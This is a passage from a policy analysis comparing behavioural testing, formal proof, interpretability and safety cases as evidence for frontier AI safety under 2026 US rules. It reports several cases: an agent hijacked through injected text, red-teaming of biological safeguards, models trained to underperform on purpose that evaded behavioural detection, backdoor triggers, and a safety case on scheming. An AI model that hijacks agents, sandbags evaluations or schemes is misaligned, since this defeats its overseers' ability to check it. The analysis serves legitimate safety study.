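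The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things in consultation with other officials.

One is a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model has crossed it. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

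The other is a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which might be long before the public can use the model. For a model like Mythos Preview, they would end before the first banks and technology companies received it. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer could offer a single day.

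The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A score above the threshold means that a model is powerful enough for the government to want early access, not that the model has failed. Early access is partly meant to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This is a sensible use of a capability test, because it relies on showing that the model has an ability. The order does not call for evidence that the model is safe.

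Evaluation seems to be entrenched beyond the staff and habits of one institute. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the new process might build on CAISI's evaluations because so much technical expertise is concentrated there. But the order does not name CAISI, and it gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The transfer to the NSA was an opportunity to try another method, but the administration still chose benchmarks and a capability threshold.

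Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Outside researchers will find its results hard to check because the benchmarks are classified. The Federation of American Scientists published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* in October 2026, under a web heading about strengthening the order. The paper objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

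### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies much less on model tests. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The text sets out four layers (quoted at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

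Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent "auditor or evaluator" each assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

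The external assessor therefore examines the company's controls, monitoring and detection, rather than directly testing whether the model is dangerous. Evidence for a control argument would suit this task well, whether from test attacks like METR's at Anthropic or from examining a monitor that reads the model's internal signals. The accord would also allow an ordinary test report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a single testing method or establish a common, government-appointed auditor.

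The main federal provisions are all voluntary for developers:

| Provision | Kind of evidence or oversight | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements | Tests before and after release, and joint research | CAISSI with the developer |
| June order, benchmarking | Classified tests of cyber capabilities | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding on the threshold |
| June order, early access | Access to the model, with no method specified | The government |
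| Accord, layers one and two | Internal controls, and internal checks on them | The company |
| Accord, layer three | External audit or evaluation of the controls | An assessor who works with the company |
| Accord, layer four | Board oversight | Independent directors |

The accord does not specify how much an assessor will see. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed a system of private auditors for frontier developers, would define this access through four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more non-public information and a more complete view of the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company,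 but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

They would also attach conditions to every finding, so that it lapses when its assumptions stop being true. The accord has no comparable rule, so a company could have its monitoring assessed in January, replace the model in March and still cite the January result.

The signatories have agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happens, lawmakers will again have based legislation on voluntary company procedures. This time the procedures would include audits of controls as well as capability thresholds, so the law would recognise a wider range of evidence.

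By 8 November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, the Associated Press reported. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force has 120 days to develop recommendations, and that its remit includes standards and how companies report breaches. The recommendations are therefore likely to arrive in early 2027.

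Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies were building their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators.

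### How an institution can fix a method

A testing body can make evaluation harder to replace even if it has no legal powers. It recruits people who know how to build cyber ranges and attack safeguards, and these people can produce another test faster than they can learn to check a proof or interpret a model's internal signals. A body with $10 million a year can afford few specialists in other methods as well as its testers.

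Software gives evaluations a further advantage. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, its free, open-source framework for running evaluations, and METR has since moved its own task suite to it. An Inspect evaluation combines a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a scorer that grades the results. Anyone can reuse these parts, so each new test takes less work than the last. Researchers can also run open-weight models in Inspect and add code that reads the models' activations, but this requires them to supply much more themselves. Nobody created this advantage in order to exclude other methods.

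Access agreements could be a more rigid obstacle. If a contract covers only prompts and answers, testers who want to examine activations must renegotiate with a company that may have good security reasons to refuse. The EU's Code of Practice avoids part of this problem with its rules on access to activations and gradients. Most of the institutes' contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many have this limit.

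Old scores also make new scores more useful. Because Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had both attacked the same network, AISI could report that Mythos Preview completed six more steps. Abdu and Jacobs observe that evaluations are built to apply one generic procedure to many systems, which makes the systems directly comparable on some dimension. A new method based on model internals would have no earlier results for comparison, and its results might not be comparable between models with different architectures. An official who wants to know whether risk is rising therefore has good reason to ask for a score from an established evaluation.

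This last advantage has weakened in the United States because CAISI stopped publishing and the new cyber benchmarks are classified. This secrecy also makes it harder for researchers working on other methods to show that their method would have caught something the official tests missed, because they cannot see the results.

CAISI's influence on standards may matter most. In March, NIST (2026) announced a research collaboration meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices for measuring AI systems. California's SB 53 refers to national standards, so a NIST guideline that covered only behavioural tests could become part of developers' binding frameworks there. NIST reports that CAISI also agreed to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a federal AI platform. If officials come to expect a test report before they buy, developers will have a commercial reason to produce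 one.

### Testing bodies as places to try other methods

The strongest evidence in the institutes' favour is that their tests have made products safer. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with text that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time and would have let an outsider control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

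AISI tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of models that did not refuse harmful requests, and the written reasoning of the system that monitored conversations. This was still red-teaming, but the testers saw far more than a model's answers. An institute that has gained a developer's trust through ordinary tests may be in a better position to ask for such access than a newcomer with an untried method.

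AISI has also compared behavioural tests with other methods. In an experiment published in December 2025, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Purely behavioural methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising but were still not dependable. Further training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming on purpose, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

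Few organisations outside the leading developers could run such a comparison, and AISI published a result that reflected poorly on its main method. AISI also works on safety cases and funds alignment research. These activities count against the claim that a testing body will inevitably defend testing.

CAISI has its own reason to look inside models. In 2025, the Commerce Department said the centre's duties included searching foreign AI systems for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour. A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a random string of 20 letters, there are about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, and no test suite will find it by chance. Examining the model's weights and activations at least offers another way to search, and with open-weight models the centre can do this without anyone's permission.

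Even evaluations of behaviour need to become more thorough as models act for longer without supervision. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how AI agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that earlier methods might check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. They would miss a serious mistake along the way unless someone examined every step.

Neither institute has authority over release, so neither can reject a proof or require a test as a condition of it. There is therefore no legal lock-in. Tests still have a strong practical advantage, which AISI has had enough money, staff and access to work against. With an eighth of AISI's budget and no permanent director, CAISI is much more likely to repeat the tests it already has, even though its remit would allow it to do more.

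## Other routes to assurance and how ready they are

A rule that entrenches tests does little harm if developers and regulators have nothing else that can support a useful claim about a frontier model. Mathematical guarantees, mechanistic evidence and evidence about how a company manages risk can each support some useful claims today, but they seldom support claims about dangerous capabilities, on which most of the current rules depend.

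### How a quantitative guarantee works

The fullest description of the mathematical route is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Its 17 authors include Alessandro Abate, now the lead scientific adviser to the EU's AI Office. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
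- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not

In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to have none of a listed set of security flaws. The world model defines which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. If the verifier finds a proof that the translation meets the specification, nobody needs to know how the language model produced it.

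Another of their examples is a system that diagnoses patients. Its world model has to describe human physiology and the environmental causes of disease, which nobody can write down as precisely as the rules of a programming language.

The approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that may have taken enormous effort to produce. People therefore have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the AI that found the proof.

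Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are at Level 1, standardised test sets at Level 2 and a form of automated red-teaming at Level 4. At Level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, which is certain to hold if the world model is right. They think strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. On this scale, tests are a weak form of verification, so most of the evidence developers publish today belongs in the lower half.

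### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the real world is too complex to model accurately. Suppose researchers prove that a system stays safe for *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is 0.1%, this lower limit is about 90% after 100 steps, but only 37% after 1,000.

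The calculation accounts for the uncertainty, but it shows that a guarantee for a long task needs an extremely accurate model. Estimating *ε* also requires real-world observations, which brings back some of the problems of testing.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to escape control must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But humans may not be able to read an accurate model inside a powerful AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank opaque learned simulators near the bottom of their scale for world models. They also acknowledge that an accurate model of human behaviour might amount to an artificial general intelligence. To avoid needing one, they propose specifying a whole set of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A larger set makes it harder to build a useful system that passes.

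Finally, they reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a fair point against tests, since developers often don't state their assumption that test prompts resemble real use, but it doesn't make a proof easier to obtain.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the size and complexity of deep learning models make verification mathematically intractable. Even proving that a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter is an NP-complete problem, one of a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

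A developer can sometimes guarantee a property without analysing the network, so that result is less damaging than it sounds. In the example, a few lines of code that capitalise the first letter of every sentence would guarantee the property. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly propose verifying a system's outputs, or the system as a whole, instead of each neural network in it.

The method works only if a program can recognise a violation. No simple program can recognise harmful advice, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a robust definition of "harmful" for a chatbot would need a very detailed world model. A rougher definition might work in ordinary conversations but fail once a capable AI optimises for it.

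They also suggest easier targets, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a synthesiser would reduce the danger from a model that contains dangerous knowledge of biology, but the proof would apply only to the synthesiser, and the model would still contain that knowledge.

### Safeguarded AI's move towards cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

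ARIA has since turned away from that goal. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. The programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for the work because he now expected general models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. In the revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now builds tools for proving properties of software, hardware and control systems, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

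Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes several technical aims for the programme. One is a common mathematical language for systems that mix ordinary software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Another is a shared database that can reject any change submitted without a valid proof, so that many AI agents can build on one another's results. A third is better tools for people to check specifications, since an error in a specification would undermine every proof that depends on it.

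A direct proof may not be feasible for a neural network that controls something like a power grid, so the programme is interested in certificates. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its resting point, the system is stable. Researchers can train a neural network to propose such a function, then check it with a small, trusted program.

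Formal proof has usually been too expensive for ordinary software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, a rate of roughly 340 lines per person per year.

AI is bringing this cost down. The call cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs that provably met 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean, all languages for writing verified programs.

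The programme's published results are modest so far. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page features HASH, a start-up that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA scheduled the first cybersecurity projects to start on 1 September 2026, in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for review. ARIA includes the attacks because a proof shows only that a component meets its specification, which may omit a real danger, so even a programme devoted to proof needs adversarial testing.

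The programme is now seeking guarantees for the things AI builds and for the defences around critical systems, which also changes what it could offer to AI regulation. A verified firewall limits what a human or AI attacker can do, but a regulator could not use it to judge whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. Such guarantees would be most useful in a control argument, for example as proof that the software isolating a model has no exploitable flaw of a specified kind.

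### The Signal proof

AI can speed up this kind of work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers used it to verify core code of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The work took four weeks and would historically have taken expert teams years, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

People and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed each one. AI agents then wrote the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million linking it to the individual instructions of the compiled program. Because the proof covers the compiled program instead of the source code, it also covers errors that a compiler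 might have introduced. To check the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure.

The proof still depends on parts that people must accept without proof. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, these are about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, or 0.4% of the total, and assumptions about the low-level cryptographic components. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, which relays reporting by Wired, notes that the project did not cover the whole Signal app and that DeepMind benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation. DeepMind has not disclosed the cost.

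Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, warned against letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to letting candidates set their own exam. People would therefore need to review the specifications, which is likely to limit how far the method can scale.

Signal was also a favourable case, because cryptographers can state precisely what its code should do. Nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose model. The result greatly strengthens the case for proofs about the software around frontier models, but it hardly changes the prospects for proving how a model itself will behave.

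### What probes and patching measure

The simplest tool for gathering mechanistic evidence is a linear probe. Researchers collect examples with and without a property, such as deceptive and honest replies, and record the model's activations for each one. The probe computes *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations at some point in the network, *w* is a list of weights, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the result is high for deceptive replies and low for honest ones. The probe can then score a new reply, even one that looks honest.

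The best published results are strong. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes separated honest from strategically deceptive responses with scores of 0.96 to 0.999, where 1.0 is perfect. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. In another study they cite, probes showed that a reasoning model's internal signal for refusing a request fell sharply partway through its reasoning, before it wrote an answer. This "refusal cliff" could not be seen from the answers alone.

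If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe with these error rates would catch 95 to 99 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. A developer could use the probe to choose responses for closer review, but could not treat each flag as proof of deception. The error rates might also be worse for kinds of deception missing from the training examples.

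A probe shows that a model contains certain information, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers investigate this with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, such as a harmful request that it refuses and a similar harmless one that it answers. They then run the harmful request again, replacing one component's activations with those from the harmless request. If the model now complies, that component helped cause the refusal. In ablation, a related method, they remove the component's contribution and measure how much the refusal rate falls.

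Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, makes both methods harder to interpret because one neuron can help represent several unrelated features. A major attempt to separate these features used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Ideally, each entry has a single meaning a person can understand.

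The results have disappointed many researchers. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, or even random baselines, on practical tasks. Other researchers found sparse autoencoders fragile when they tried to steer a model's behaviour through its features, or had doubts about using automatically labelled features to detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical methods, and identify Anthropic as the main exception to this shift.

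These failures matter most for claims that something is absent from a model. A developer would need a nearly complete account of a model's internals to show that it has no dangerous goal of any kind, and sparse autoencoders were supposed to help provide that account. But a good probe may be enough to detect a known kind of deception.

### Blind audits for hidden objectives

In a blind auditing experiment, one team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. Seth and Sankarapu cite one in which teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed a team that had no access to the data. This is good evidence that outside auditors can find a hidden objective if they see more than the model's outputs. However, the teams differed in their access to data as well as in their tools, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from interpretability.

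Finding one planted objective also does not show how often auditors would miss one. To estimate that, researchers would have to repeat the exercise with many models, including some with nothing to find. The UK AI Security Institute used such a mixture in its experiment with deliberately underperforming models. Methods that used model internals looked promising in that experiment but were not dependable.

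Seth and Sankarapu judged in 2026 that researchers can already produce narrow mechanistic evidence for specific claims when a laboratory cooperates. They do not know whether outside verifiers could reproduce that evidence with the access that laws provide, and they propose a pilot to find out.

### A pilot with numerical floors

The pilot concerns one claim at a time, and each step limits what the developer or the verifier can adjust afterwards:

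1. The developer states a claim of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier must be able to check it on prompts that the verifier controls.
2. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies a linear probe, a patching result that identifies the components behind the refusal, and a comparison showing that the mechanism emerged during safety training.
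3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum results in advance. The two sides may agree on stricter ones, but not on weaker ones.
4. The verifier reproduces the results in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the model's weights and training data sealed.
5. Both sides work within a fixed computing budget, for example one day on a single high-end chip.
6. The verifier publishes a report, including when the attempt fails.

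Under the suggested minimums, the probe must score at least 0.95 on scenarios not used to train it, and removing the identified components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The third requirement is by far the weakest, because any difference above zero between the results before and after training would pass.

Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller-scale patching can run in secure enclaves for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Full patching of models with more than 405 billion parameters is not yet practical in these enclaves. Comparing a model with its version from before safety training also requires access to that earlier version, which developers have commercial reasons to protect.

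Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to be that the pilot could replace one kind of weak assurance with another. A probe might give the same result every time but track something that accompanies the refusal without causing it. Removing a component might reliably change the refusal rate even though other parts of the network contribute more to refusals. A regulator could then mistake a reproducible measurement for an explanation of the model's behaviour.

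They reply that none of the pilot's three results is meant to be decisive on its own. The probe shows that a signal is present, patching tests whether the signal affects behaviour, and the comparison shows when the signal appeared. If all three results agree, coincidence is a less likely explanation. They add that if the pilot fails to make the evidence reproducible, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

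This is a reasonable answer to accidental error but a less convincing one to a developer that wants to pass. All the evidence comes from the same model, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train it so that its internals look right but don't control its behaviour in use. Keeping the verifier's prompts secret would make this harder, though not impossible.

The pilot also cannot show that a model lacks hidden objectives, although their paper starts from the argument that behavioural tests cannot do so. The pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of prompts, and "this model has no hidden objective" is not such a claim. If the pilot succeeds, it will provide better evidence about properties such as refusal, for which tests already work fairly well. It would also show whether outsiders can reproduce mechanistic evidence, which they would have to do before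 a regulator could rely on it for harder claims.

### Organisational assurance

Some evidence of safety comes from how a company manages its system. Change control covers who may alter the system, who must approve changes and how the company can reverse them. Staff competence means that the people who build, test and approve a model have the skills and time to notice problems. Safety governance determines who accepts a risk and who can stop a release. Evidence such as approval records, training records, incident reviews and interviews can give outsiders grounds to believe that the system in use is the one the company assessed, and that someone will catch mistakes.

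A frontier model that writes or approves code inside a large company could make one simple error that passes through ordinary controls and does enormous damage, even if the model is not malicious. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two examples of such errors in conventional software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

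The reviewers also describe how a company's competence could decline. Staff who rely too heavily on AI may stop maintaining the safeguards that would catch a later, more dangerous model. A capability test of the current model would not detect this, but an auditor who examined how carefully engineers reviewed AI-written code might.

There is still little evidence of this kind about frontier developers. The reviewers looked for documents that are routine in other safety-critical industries, such as a list of hazards, estimates of each risk and the safety requirements that follow from them. DeepMind had not published any with its safety case, so the reviewers could not tell whether they existed. Organisational evidence cannot make up for poor technical evidence, because a company can carefully follow and document an inadequate procedure.

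### Safety cases as a way to combine evidence

A developer can combine evidence from every route in a safety case, which usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The developer splits a main claim, for instance that a company can safely use a model internally, into smaller claims that each need their own support. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons a step might fail even if the evidence for it is sound.

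For the claim about internal use, test results could show what the model can do. A proof could cover the software that isolates the model, a probe could support the claim that a monitor detects deception, and change records could show that nobody had altered the safeguards since the assessment. The format also requires the developer to explain how this evidence fits together.

Combined evidence can be much stronger than any single piece, but only if the pieces fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, a standard engineering method for calculating how failures combine. If two monitors each miss one attack in 100 and their errors are independent, only one attack in 10,000 will get past both. If both depend on the same signal inside the model, close to one in 100 could still get past both. Developers who combine several kinds of evidence therefore also need evidence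 that the pieces fail independently.

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind claims that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It reasons that a model could cause such harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also had situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it operates in. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

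Six reviewers, from organisations including City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI, each spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for stating its reasoning unusually clearly, but found serious gaps in what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether the case concerned only the language model or also its tools and memory. It limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant one research team or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

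The reviewers' most important criticism is of the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind supported this claim mainly by arguing that ordinary oversight of employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled saboteurs. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures suggest otherwise, because neither needed any stealth.

CrowdStrike is the stronger counterexample because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as their financial threshold for severe harm. Both failures were accidents, so they are only indirect evidence about deliberate sabotage. But they show that a single change can get past a company's controls and cause harm on this scale.

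The weakness in this part of the argument is the link between stealth and harm, so DeepMind could measure the model's stealth perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A list of evaluation results would not have included that link for anyone to question. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is therefore good evidence that the safety case format helps outsiders find faults in a developer's reasoning.

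It also shows that a safety case does not by itself move a developer away from tests, since DeepMind's case depends heavily on behavioural evaluations. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind used the case to decide whether to deploy the model or wrote it only as research. They point out that a case needs an expiry rule, because DeepMind relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are actively trying to improve some of them.

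In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. This could change the mix of evidence more than a requirement only at release. If developers had to make the case before a run began, they would have no finished model to evaluate. They could use results from smaller or earlier models, but they would also need to show that they could contain the new model, secure its weights and stop the run if something went wrong. For those claims, proofs about software and evidence about the organisation would be at least as relevant as capability tests.

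### What each route can support today

No single route is best for every claim, and the most suitable evidence depends on what the developer wants to show.

| Claim | Best evidence available today | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | A successful test | Whether it would succeed in real conditions |
| A capable team with stated tools could not get the model to do the task | A well-resourced evaluation | Whether better tools would succeed |
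| A monitor detects most deception of a known kind | A probe with measured error rates, plus adversarial tests | New kinds of deception |
| The model has no hidden objective | An audit with access to internals and training data, plus tests | How often such audits miss an objective |
| A piece of software around the model meets its specification | A machine-checked proof | Whether the specification and assumptions are right |
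| The system in use is the one the company assessed | Change records that an outsider has checked | Whether the original assessment was sound |
| The overall risk is acceptable | A safety case that outsiders have reviewed | The weakest step in the argument |

The claim about software is the only one for which another route could replace much of the testing now, and even there ARIA pays a red team to look for what the proof leaves out. For claims about capability, no other route can substitute for testing, so entrenching evaluations currently does little harm. It does more harm for claims about hidden objectives, containment and the company's own controls, where a regulator that accepted a test report alone would miss evidence that developers could already provide.

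## Whether the rules weaken incentives to develop other routes

Most alternatives to testing need more research before they could support claims about dangerous capabilities. Laws that call for tests might discourage developers from paying for that research, or might encourage it by giving them a reason to look for cheaper or more reliable evidence.

### When a testing law discourages research

The following model is only an illustration. A developer is considering research on another assurance route, which will succeed with probability *p*. Success would bring a private benefit *b*, such as a product that fails less often. It might also let the developer drop some tests and save compliance costs *s*, but only if the regulator gives credit for the new evidence, which has probability *q*. If the research costs *c*, it is worth funding when

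*p*(*b* + *qs*) > *c*

The table assumes a 20% chance of success, a private benefit of 100 and a possible saving of 200, with both amounts in the same arbitrary units.

| Situation | Expected return | Cost | Does the developer invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing law | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Testing law, no credit for other evidence | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Testing law, no credit, and compliance takes scarce staff | 20 | 25 | No |
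| Testing law, 50% chance of credit, and compliance takes scarce staff | 40 | 25 | Yes |

A law that requires testing but gives no credit for other methods does not by itself change a developer's decision to research them, because the developer already had its own reasons to do so. The developer stops investing only if compliance also takes engineers and computing power away from the research, which makes the research more expensive. A law that gives credit can lead to more research than having no law. For example, a project that costs 30 would lose money without the law but would be worth funding with a 50% chance of credit.

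With these figures, the developer needs only a 12.5% chance of credit to keep investing after the cost rises to 25. If the research had a 10% chance of success instead of 20%, the developer would need a 75% chance of credit. Credit also helps little when a new method can replace only a few tests. If the possible saving were 20 instead of 200, even certain credit would raise the return only to 24, below the cost of 25. A proof that a system refuses some biological-weapons requests would have this problem, since a developer would still have to run most of the tests.

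The EU's Code of Practice gives its clearest credit for low benchmark scores, so developers have almost no chance of similar credit for other evidence unless the AI Office interprets the Code generously. Under California's SB 53, a developer can drop an expensive test by amending its framework, whether or not it has found anything better, so the potential saving gives it no reason to research other methods.

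The Code's rules on access to activations and gradients may also make it easier for outside researchers to study a model's internals. And if compliance makes staff scarce, the shortage may not last. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people doing technical AI safety work grows by 21% a year. If compliance testing took a fifth of them, the number left for other work would return to the original total in about 14 months at that rate. New recruits could not immediately replace experienced researchers, and compliance work might grow too, but a one-off increase in testing would probably delay other research rather than end it.

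### How testing could keep an early lead

The model treats each project separately, but a method often becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that this can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the most efficient.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces an example from Arthur that compares two methods. The first adopter gets a benefit of 10 from method A or 4 from method B. Every ten adoptions of a method raise its benefit, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. After 90 adoptions, A would be worth 19 and B would be worth 31. But people arrive one at a time, and each chooses the method that is better at that moment. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to later adopters, so nobody ever tries B. If the first 100 people had all chosen B, their total benefit would have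 been more than a fifth higher.

A subsidy could get B started, but waiting makes it more expensive. At the start, the subsidy would have to make up the difference for 20 adopters, at a total cost of about 63. After 50 people had adopted A, it would have to do so for 37 adopters, at a total cost of about 207. Regulatory credit could serve as the subsidy for a new assurance route, so regulators who expect to need that route have a reason to offer credit early.

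The economist Paul David made a similar argument about the standard typewriter keyboard in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). According to Puffert, David listed three conditions that together make a practice hard to change:

- the parts of a system have to fit one another
- a common technique becomes more valuable as more people use it
- investments in equipment or skills are hard to reverse

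Frontier-model testing meets the first two reasonably well. Capability thresholds, test suites and reporting rules fit together, and shared software and old scores make each new test more useful. The investment is less durable, because developers have to replace test suites as models become too capable for them, but they may replace one test with another instead of changing methods. Puffert describes the same pattern in railways, where none of the original equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in use, but its track gauge is, because new track had to fit existing trains and new trains had to fit existing track. George Stephenson took the gauge from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes use it today, although most engineers have favoured a broader one.

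In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that such stories rarely show a real economic failure. An early choice can have lasting effects and still be the best choice. It can also turn out badly even though nobody could have known better at the time. The mistake was avoidable only if people could have recognised a better outcome and reached it at an acceptable cost, but did not. They consider avoidable lock-in very hard to establish. In the keyboard case, they point to studies that gave the rival Dvorak layout an advantage of at most 2% to 6%, too little to justify retraining typists.

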